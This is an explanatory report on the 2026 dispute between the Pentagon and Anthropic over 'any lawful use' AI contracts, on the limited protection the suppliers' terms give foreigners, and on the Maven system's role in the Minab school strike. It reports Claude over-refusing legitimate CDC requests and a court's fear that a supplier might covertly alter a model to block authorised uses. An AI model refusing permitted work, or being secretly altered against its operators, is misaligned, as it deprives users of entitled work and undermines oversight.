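Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then extended the demand to every contract for AI services. In the strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, he ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to these contracts within 180 days, by 8 July. Suppliers' usage policies were no longer to limit lawful military applications. Hegseth also wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

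An "any lawful use" term lets the government use a system for anything its own law permits. A supplier that refuses certain uses takes into account the interests of the people those uses would hurt, even if the state does not. Under the new term, only the state decides how much those interests count. This matters much more to people whom American law hardly protects than to people it already protects well.

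### Anthropic's refusal and the two lawsuits

Anthropic's objections were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance of Americans that existing law was not written to address. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable", but said the department had other suppliers who had never raised them.

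He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel firms to supply what national security requires. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic's product was a danger to the armed forces and the second that it was essential to them.

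Amodei refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. One of the two laws he used defines this as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The department's 2012 instructions describe such adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

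Because Hegseth had acted under two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results conflict. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government illegally punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair procedure. She also found no evidence for the fear of sabotage. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, and it can't alter or switch off a model once the department has deployed it.

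On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work the department considered authorised, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

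For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and defence work, but Lin's decision blocks the government-wide ban and the order against contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

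The judges have been deciding whether the government may blacklist a supplier over a disagreement like this one, and how far courts should defer to it on national security. Harm to foreigners isn't at issue, just as it wasn't in the tariff case. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon wouldn't have to buy from a company that restricts how its AI is used. Lin wrote that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes, and it had already chosen others.

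### What the suppliers' terms cover

OpenAI signed an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It published extracts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and added more on 2 March after heavy criticism. Google signed on 27 April, as Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports. Google hasn't published its terms, but journalists have quoted from them.

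The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies that have agreed to "lawful operational use" on the department's classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The table compares the terms of the two companies whose wording is best known with the terms Anthropic wanted to keep.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms | Google's terms |
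|---|---|---|---|
| **What the Pentagon may do** | Most military and foreign intelligence work | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| **Limit on surveillance** | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals | "Should not" serve domestic mass surveillance |
| **Whom it protects** | Americans | US persons and nationals | People in the United States |
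| **Limit on weapons** | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | "Should not" serve autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| **Whom it protects** | Anyone a weapon might hit | Anyone a weapon might hit | Anyone a weapon might hit |
| **Who can enforce the limits** | Anthropic, but only by invoking the contract | OpenAI, with its own filters or by ending the contract | Apparently nobody outside the government |

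The surveillance limits all protect only US persons or people in the United States. In surveillance law, a US person is chiefly a citizen or permanent resident, regardless of location. An American in Nairobi therefore qualifies, but a Kenyan there does not, nor does a Brazilian studying in Ohio on a temporary visa. OpenAI's wording excludes the Brazilian student, but Google's covers her while she is in the United States.

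*Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) includes an example that suggests how many people these definitions exclude. US Special Operations Command bought location data in bulk from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of the users were American, Laperruque calculates, the military would have been collecting sensitive information on nearly a million Americans. OpenAI's clause forbids only intentional tracking, and the military could still argue that it had not tracked them intentionally. On the same assumption, about 97 million users were foreign, and the clause wouldn't protect them even from intentional tracking.

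OpenAI reports that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use its services without a new agreement. The NSA intercepts communications around the world, so its exclusion helps foreigners as well as Americans. This restriction was probably not meant for foreigners, but it does more than any other part of OpenAI's agreement to spare them from surveillance.

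Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the provision was in the contract (*OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, 2026). Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. The same week, OpenAI's head of national security wrote that she would want to work with the NSA under the right safeguards.

The weapons limits are different because they protect anyone an autonomous weapon might harm, regardless of nationality, and the people harmed by American weapons are usually foreigners. But Anthropic's stated objection is that AI is not reliable enough yet. A limit based on unreliability protects bystanders from a machine's mistakes. It would not protect people the government deliberately killed with a more accurate machine, and it might be lifted once the machines improved. It also leaves officers free to use a model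 for advice on targets, as US Central Command reportedly did with Claude in the war with Iran.

OpenAI's limit applies only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control, so it adds little to the existing rules. It would matter more if the government loosened those rules. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stand today, and that later changes will not affect its terms. The published wording supports this claim best for the directive on testing autonomous weapons, because it cites that directive by date.

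Enforcement is weak in all these arrangements, but to varying degrees. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or block a forbidden use by technical means. OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a violation because it runs its models in the cloud behind its own filters, and its security-cleared engineers work alongside the department. If it does notice one, the remedy it mentions is to end the contract, which might deter the Pentagon but would not compensate the victim. Filters built to catch surveillance of Americans also would not be designed to flag the same request about Kenyans.

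Google has conceded more than OpenAI. Its contract gives it no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, which cites The Information. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* adds that Google can't see what users ask its models on networks cut off from the internet. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer interviewed in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), reads the terms as obliging Google to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful government use. But he warns that OpenAI has published less of its contract, and that the unpublished parts may undermine its assurances.

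In 2018, after employ
ees' protests made it give up a contract for analysing drone footage, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The pledge covered foreigners as well as Americans. Google removed it in February 2025, and signed the classified deal despite opposition from some 600 employees in April 2026.

Foreigners can't enforce any of these terms themselves, since they are not parties to the contracts.

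### A model that rarely refuses

A model's refusals can protect people the contract leaves out. A model trained not to help choose people to kill will usually refuse regardless of the target's nationality. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to rank targets for drone strikes.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (September 2026) describes a Pentagon contract document that required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models", defined as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both parties on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of the contract that day.

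OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that OpenAI ever agreed to the clause. OpenAI's spokesman said that the department had proposed the language in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. The government's lawyer at first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had approached OpenAI. Days afterwards, the lawyer told The Intercept that the document was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesman said that the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

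The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft, so it had good reason to take the clause as agreed. But government offices sometimes release the wrong file, and the denials are consistent with each other. The documents are strong evidence that the Pentagon asked for such models, but only weak evidence that OpenAI promised them. The version signed on 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text under it, and publishing that text would probably settle the matter.

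There can be good reasons to want a low refusal rate. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which needs to ask about dangerous germs. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The contract document doesn't indicate which requests the Pentagon had in mind. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means a model with few safeguards or none. If so, a foreigner's protection would depend on the law and on the judgement of the officer using the model.

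### What American law lets the government do to foreigners

OpenAI's published terms refer to the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) and Executive Order 12333. These are the main American rules on surveillance, and all of them treat foreigners abroad very differently from Americans.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. In 1990, the Supreme Court considered a case in which American drug agents had searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without an American warrant. It held that the amendment did not apply to searches of property abroad if the owner was a foreigner with no real connection to the United States. The amendment generally protects foreigners living in the United States but not those in other countries.

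Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, governs much of the surveillance that passes through American companies. When OpenAI signed, the law let the government target foreigners it reasonably believed to be abroad and compel American firms to hand over those people's messages. A special court reviewed the government's procedures and the broad categories of information it sought, usually once a year, but did not approve individual targets. To target an American, the government had to persuade the court that the person was probably an agent of a foreign power. It could target a foreigner without suspecting them of anything, as long as it expected to obtain foreign intelligence, a term that covers information about the conduct of American foreign affairs as well as terrorism and espionage.

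Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, covers most intelligence collection abroad that FISA doesn't regulate, and no court approves that collection. Laperruque names several programmes under the order that gathered data on millions of people. One of them, SOMALGET, recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas, according to documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked. The Bahamas is a friendly country, and hardly any of the people on those calls can have been of interest to American intelligence. Military and intelligence agencies also rely on the order when they buy data from commercial brokers.

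These powers are much older than the AI contracts, but a shortage of listeners who knew their language protected most foreigners better than the law did. A model that transcribes, translates and summarises calls removes that protection. Anthropic applied Amodei's argument that existing law was not written for what AI can do only to Americans, but the argument is stronger for foreigners because Americans at least have the Fourth Amendment to fall back on.

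### The executive order that protects every nationality

American law does contain one set of privacy protections that applies to everyone, whatever their nationality and wherever they live. Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022, requires American agencies to respect people's privacy when they collect signals intelligence, which means intercepting communications and other electronic signals. Agencies may collect only what is necessary for a validated intelligence priority, and the intrusion must be proportionate to that priority. They may not collect signals intelligence to suppress dissent or to disadvantage people because of their race or religion. The order allows bulk collection for fewer purposes than targeted collection.

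Some foreigners can also complain through their own country's authorities, who pass the complaint to an official in the US intelligence community. A dissatisfied complainant can appeal to a review court inside the Justice Department. Complainants don't have to prove that anybody spied on them, which would usually be impossible. They learn only that the reviewers either found no violation or ordered a remedy, not which.

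Europe had the bargaining power to get this. In 2020, the European Union's highest court struck down the arrangement that let American companies receive Europeans' personal data, partly because Europeans had no adequate remedy against American surveillance. The companies needed a new arrangement, and the order made it possible. Only people from places the US attorney general has approved, chiefly the EU, Britain and Switzerland, have the right to complain. A clothing worker in Lesotho benefits from the general rules but has nowhere to complain if an agency breaks them, much as Lesotho had no useful way to retaliate against the tariffs.

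The order was still in force in March 2026, but it was unclear how much protection it gave under the Trump administration, as Irion wrote in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* (2026). A president can revoke the order without asking Congress, and can secretly add to its list of permitted purposes if publishing the change would endanger national security. In January 2025, Trump removed the Democratic members of the independent board that was supposed to check the complaints system, which left the board without a quorum.

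A lower EU court upheld the data arrangement in September 2025, but it judged the facts as of 2023, when the European Commission approved the arrangement. Its decision therefore gives little information about how American agencies behave now.

Even if the agencies follow Executive Order 14086 faithfully, it leaves a large gap because it concerns signals intelligence and so doesn't seem to cover location data that the military buys. OpenAI's published clause on intelligence activities names Executive Order 12333 but not 14086. OpenAI's terms require compliance with applicable law, so 14086 still binds the Pentagon while it is in force. But if a president revoked it, the published terms would not clearly preserve its protections.

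### Whether suppliers owe foreigners the same protection

Kristina Irion, who teaches data law at the University of Amsterdam, thinks the dispute should worry the rest of the world. In her view, the companies had no moral objection to mass surveillance itself, since even Anthropic's reservation covered only Americans. She expects contractual limits to fail and thinks only restrictions built into the models would be reliable, though bad for business. She would prefer binding international rules, and she wants the EU to demand the same safeguards for its citizens' data that Americans have.

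Irion argued in 2009 that if American law expressly permits surveillance abroad, people should assume that American agencies carry it out. The documents Snowden leaked in 2013 proved her right. This is a good reason not to assume that a legal power will go unused, but it doesn't establish that the Pentagon now uses commercial language models to watch whole foreign populations. Irion thinks the Pentagon is currently too busy fighting to do so.

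A defender of the contracts could reply that a government is more dangerous to its own citizens than to foreigners. The US government can tax, prosecute and imprison a baker in Ohio, but it can do very little to one in Lyon. Surveillance at home can also help a government stay in office by intimidating its opponents, and voters can then no longer correct its other abuses. This justifies stricter limits at home, probably much stricter.

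It is a weaker reason for having no limits abroad. The United States can refuse a foreigner a visa, freeze their bank account or pass their messages to a government that will arrest them. Where American forces are fighting, surveillance can lead to an air strike, which is worse than most of what the US government could do to the baker in Ohio. Many people living in those places also fall under Goodin's exception for people whose own government can't protect them.

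Another reply is that elected governments, not companies, should set military policy. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that a company may decline the Pentagon's business but can't embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had suggested that the department phone it for permission whenever it needed an exception. That would be impractical for air defence. Khlaaf, a critic of the contracts, also worries that private corporations are making decisions in warfare that should be left to states.

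Thayer makes a strong argument that the people most accountable to Americans should define the terms of war. But foreigners can't vote out the US government or Anthropic's directors, so a supplier's veto would be a poor substitute for the voice that Benvenisti thinks governments owe them. It might still occasionally help them by accident. A fixed limit in a contract is much less intrusive than a veto over particular operations, because the Pentagon knows about it in advance and can buy elsewhere.

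The defenders' best reply is that foreign intelligence does a great deal of good. It can uncover a planned attack, show that a government is breaking an arms treaty or warn an ally of an invasion, and many of the people it saves are foreigners. An agency looking for unknown plotters may have to search many innocent people's data, so a supplier that extended its ban on mass surveillance of Americans to the whole world could prevent some of this work.

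A less demanding option for a supplier is to build on Executive Order 14086, which already requires American agencies to have a legitimate purpose and keep the intrusion proportionate, for people of every nationality. The supplier could write those two conditions into its contract and apply them to purchased data as well. OpenAI says it has locked today's rules on autonomous weapons into its agreement in case the government changes them, and it could do the same with these privacy rules. Irion would doubt that such a clause could be enforced, and on a classified network she would often be right. But the clause would require little of the Pentagon that a president has not already ordered, and it would remain in the contract if a later president revoked the order.

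## The Maven targeting system and the Minab school strike

The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies leave most decisions about foreigners to officers and the software they use. Those officers choose targets mainly with the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US officials have told reporters that the United States was responsible. American intelligence records had for years listed the building as part of a naval base. People still disagree about how much AI is to blame.

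### From data feeds to a recommended target

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI into military work. One of its first tasks was to use AI to analyze drone footage. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than the military's analysts could watch. After Google gave up its drone-footage contract in 2018, Palantir became the main partner. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project, is a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions to a human who decides.

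The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains how Maven works in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The system first brings together data that used to sit on separate screens or on printouts in different rooms. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources, such as drones, satellites and radar. Drew Cukor, the retired marine colonel who first directed the project, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

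Computer-vision models then search the pictures for aircraft, tanks and other objects of military interest, and draw a yellow box around each one. Analysts check the labels. To find possible targets, Maven also compares public information with secret records, such as the databases of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service (Defense One, 2026).

After picking a target, a user can compare the aircraft and missiles that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. This work used to take eight or nine systems. Large language models help analysts read documents. At the start of the war, the model was Anthropic's Claude, which summarised documents and let analysts ask questions in plain English.

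The amount of human review depends on the target. A truck seen on a drone feed may be gone in minutes, so officers must decide quickly. A building goes through a longer process, which Albergotti (2026) reconstructed in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* from interviews with former military leaders. Central Command keeps a list of planned targets that American analysts have compiled over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. In the last day or two before a strike, reviewers look at each target again. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel.

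Maven's main selling point is speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war. According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

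### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was once inside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. By 2026, the school had its own website and was active on social media. Reuters also found it in a list of Iranian businesses.

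The DIA's records still described the building as part of the base. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and security, officers at Central Command used those records to create coordinates for the strike, reportedly without checking them against current images. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore gave much the same explanation in March in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, citing two people who knew the inquiry's preliminary findings.

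At least one analyst had noticed the change and written a note about it in 2019, but the people who later prepared the strike never saw the note because the military's systems did not share data. This account comes from The Decoder, a technology news site, which cites a Los Angeles Times report on what investigators found.

The Pentagon's software for preparing targets also gave a more general warning, with alerts to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which cites CNN's reporting. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

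The boys' classrooms were on the ground floor and the girls' were upstairs. When staff heard that the war had begun, they decided to send the children home and started phoning parents. Many parents say the first missile hit within half an hour of the first call. According to a Red Crescent doctor, the principal and a teacher then moved a group of children to the prayer room for safety, and a second missile hit that part of the building. Airwars (2026), a British organisation that records civilian deaths, collected these accounts from Iranian media and other sources.

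Death counts from the strike have moved closer together since March. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County said 168 had been the earlier total for all the dead and lowered it to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child. The state media figure may have begun as a misreading of that earlier total. By October, Airwars had identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. A United Nations mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

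### How much of the blame belongs to AI

The first official explanations mostly cleared the technology. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, reprinted in Oman Observer). Albergotti's sources also blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists before a war. They pointed out that the military's AI is mostly meant for finding unknown or moving targets, whereas the base in Minab had probably been on a list for years.

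Later reports described a larger role for AI in the strike. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) summarises reports that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision.

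These accounts can be reconciled. People could have failed to correct the site's record, Maven could have recommended the site based on that record, and people could then have approved the recommendation too readily. Albergotti's sources were largely describing how the United States normally chooses such targets and inferring what had happened in Minab. They had good reason to blame the intelligence, but they couldn't rule out that Maven had recommended the site on the day of the strike. Bloomberg's report is more specific about Maven, but the Pentagon has not confirmed it.

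Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but can amplify an existing failure by changing the conditions in which officers judge a target. A wrong label from a database looks the same on Maven's map as a correct one. A reviewer who knows that the system draws on well over a hundred sources may also assume that several support the label when only one does.

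The United States might have hit the school without Maven. A planner with a paper list could have used the same outdated entry, and American forces have made deadly mistakes without AI. In 1988, the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. In 2015, the crew of an American gunship and the people directing it mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban target. The gunship fired on the hospital for more than an hour and killed 42 people.

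But even if Maven made no mistake, it may have contributed to the deaths by making a much larger bombing campaign possible. If CSIS is right about the tenfold increase, planners without Maven could have chosen only about 100 targets for the first day. They would have started with the ones they considered most important, and a naval compound in Minab might not have been among them.

### The claim that AI makes targeting more precise

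Albergotti argues that AI would probably have prevented the strike on the school, because it can take in far more information than human analysts, and a closer look at the satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. He compares military AI to self-driving cars, which still have horrific accidents but, he says, far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

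Neither CSIS nor Albergotti has compared strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not. CSIS gives no figures on civilian harm, and Albergotti is judging what AI could do with the right information. The idea that Maven could reduce civilian harm is still sensible, because an officer who can see where civilians are on the same map as the target should be less likely to hit them by accident, and software doesn't get tired after looking at 500 roofs.

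Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, according to specialists cited in UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, a Spanish version of an American article on the strike. Those figures were already circulating in 2024, and CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024. The accuracy figures also have little bearing on Minab, because the error there was about who used the building, and a model can recognise buildings perfectly without information about who uses them.

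Better detection can also get civilians killed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, describes a 2019 raid in the Syrian village of Barisha, in which American special forces attacked the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from work at an olive press. Maven detected their vehicle, which the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm.

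The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander apparently misidentified the people in it. Without Maven, the soldiers might never have noticed the men. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where American special forces began using Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The United States had conducted raids and drone strikes there for more than a decade, mainly against the militant group al-Shabaab. Engineers trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country, and Colin Carroll, who led the system's integration, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased when Maven arrived, and finds no evidence that the system reduced it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths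 Rose* (2026), the version in The Intercept, adds that there is no evidence of more accurate targeting.

The deaths cast some doubt on the claim that Maven protects civilians, but they don't establish that Maven caused them. The military keeps secret which strikes the software assisted, so outsiders cannot compare them with other strikes. Donald Trump also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the same year Maven arrived.

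Policy alone can change the number of strikes a great deal. Monitors counted 21 American strikes in Somalia in 2024 and at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term, according to ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation. Maven had been in the country for years by then, so its arrival cannot explain the increase. The Somalia evidence suggests that AI did not prevent a rise in civilian harm, but how much of the rise it caused, if any, is unknown.

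Even if AI makes strikes more precise, it might not reduce the number of deaths. Suppose a military strikes 100 targets and 2% of them turn out to be civilian sites, such as schools and clinics, so two strikes are wrong. If AI then cuts the error rate to 0.5% but lets the same staff strike 1,000 targets, five strikes are wrong. With ten times as many strikes, the error rate has to fall by 90% to keep the number of wrong strikes the same.

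The larger campaign has not brought a quick victory in Iran, though a defender could argue that more strikes might win the war sooner and save lives overall. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told the White House that his forces had struck most of the targets on their list. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers trying to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

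Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, thinks AI could help protect civilians, but he told O'Connor that militaries seldom request features for this and so don't get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies the existing process can make the same error faster. On this account, the main problem is what the buyer specifies. A supplier could build a tool that looks for signs of a school before every strike, but a buyer that measures success in targets per day has little reason to order one.

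### Cuts to the staff who protected civilians

The Pentagon had recently employed people to challenge such assumptions. After an American missile killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives in Kabul in 2021, the department adopted a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. ProPublica reports that about 200 people worked on it, including some 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. A former adviser put its budget at $7 million. CSIS reports that the Pentagon requested more than 300 times as much, $2.3 billion, for Maven and a related system in its 2027 budget.

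Former staff say about 90% of the programme disappeared under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who made "lethality" a priority. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is using AI in place of these staff. Hegseth also fired the military's top lawyers, whom he has called "roadblocks".

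Former staff told ProPublica that, if the programme had survived, its teams would have started preparing for a war with Iran months ahead by mapping where civilians lived and worked and updating the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected places. It isn't clear whether the Minab school was on that list. The teams might well have found the school, since the information was public, but former employees have an obvious interest in believing their work would have made the difference. The programme also had weaknesses. The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, found that the military was still slow to compensate victims and that outsiders had difficulty monitoring some of the new policies.

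Critics of extra oversight argue that the laws of war and normal targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate. This objection is serious when troops are under fire or a missile launcher is about to move, but much weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for more than a decade. Planners could have checked the building long before the war without delaying anything.

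A state can weigh the time it takes to check targets against the value it places on outsiders' lives. Suppose that one in every 500 old entries on a target list describes a building that has since become a school or clinic, and that a strike on it would kill 150 people. If a check always catches the error, each check saves 150 ÷ 500 = 0.3 lives on average. At an hour per check, an analyst saves one life for every three hours and twenty minutes of work. Checking 1,000 targets would take 125 analysts one eight-hour day.

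Now suppose the state values a foreigner's life at a hundredth of a soldier's. An analyst would then need about 333 hours of checking, or roughly two months of full-time work, to save the equivalent of one soldier. Most armies would gladly devote that much time to saving a soldier. These numbers are invented, but they would have to be very wrong before checking stopped being worthwhile, even for a government that cared very little about foreigners.

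American commanders probably never made such a calculation. Hegseth told *60 Minutes* that "we never target civilians", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and there is no good reason to think that anyone wanted to hit a school. But an institution can act as though foreigners' lives have almost no weight even if no official decided that they should. It can reward officers for supplying targets quickly, give few people the job of finding civilians, and let commanders dismiss warnings without being penalized.

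The pressure for speed also affects the reviewers who remain. Feldstein thinks they now have so little time to examine each target that mistakes are inevitable. Critics made a similar complaint at a hearing in Washington in September (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The problem varies by target, since analysts may have studied a planned site for years. But a large opening attack uses all those old files on the same day, including any that nobody has looked at recently.

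### The unpublished inquiry

On 7 March, Trump told reporters, without offering evidence, that Iran itself had hit the school. Within a week of the strike, the US military had already completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen. DIA analysts usually review all the relevant images and intelligence in a third stage, but by early July nobody had ordered that review.

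A US official told Cohen that an independent investigation had replaced it. Another of Cohen's sources said that both could have run at the same time, and that the Pentagon was "in damage control". A year earlier, a DIA review had undermined Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The White House was furious, and the agency's director later lost his job.

The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a report in April. Central Command then held on to the report because, the official said, the failures went back years and needed more study. Meanwhile, only a handful of officers could see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, although commanders still bombing Iran could have used that information to avoid another mistake.

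In March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether Maven had identified the school as a target. In July, some two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account of what had gone wrong, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Trump said he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". He also suggested, again without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the school might be AI-generated.

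The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. The closest thing to an official admission is Cooper's testimony that the attack on the school "correlated" with American strikes on the base. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame, even though the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the site.

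The families in Minab have the strongest claim to an explanation of the strike but little power to get one, since they can't vote in American elections or order the Pentagon to release files. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that governments must investigate violations of the laws of war and compensate the victims, and the UN mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The families depend on American senators and journalists, who have persisted but so far obtained mostly leaks. After Republican losses in the November midterm elections, Democrats may be in a better position to insist on an explanation.

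American governments have been more forthcoming in the past. After the Kunduz attack, the Obama administration admitted what had happened, apologised and offered a small sum, $6,000, to the families of the dead. No rule requires the Pentagon to do even this much. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that grave harm to civilians does not automatically lead to a pause in strikes, an independent audit or a public account.

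Even a government that cared only about its own people would have reasons to want the truth. Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, used to say that every innocent person killed creates at least ten new enemies. This rule of thumb can't be measured precisely, but it describes a real form of blowback. Lewis adds that a military that doesn't study the effects of its AI-assisted operations can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

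### Changes at Central Command

The military has made changes without publishing its findings. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a news site's summary of a September Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more public information about civilian activity and tightened pre-strike reviews of planned targets.

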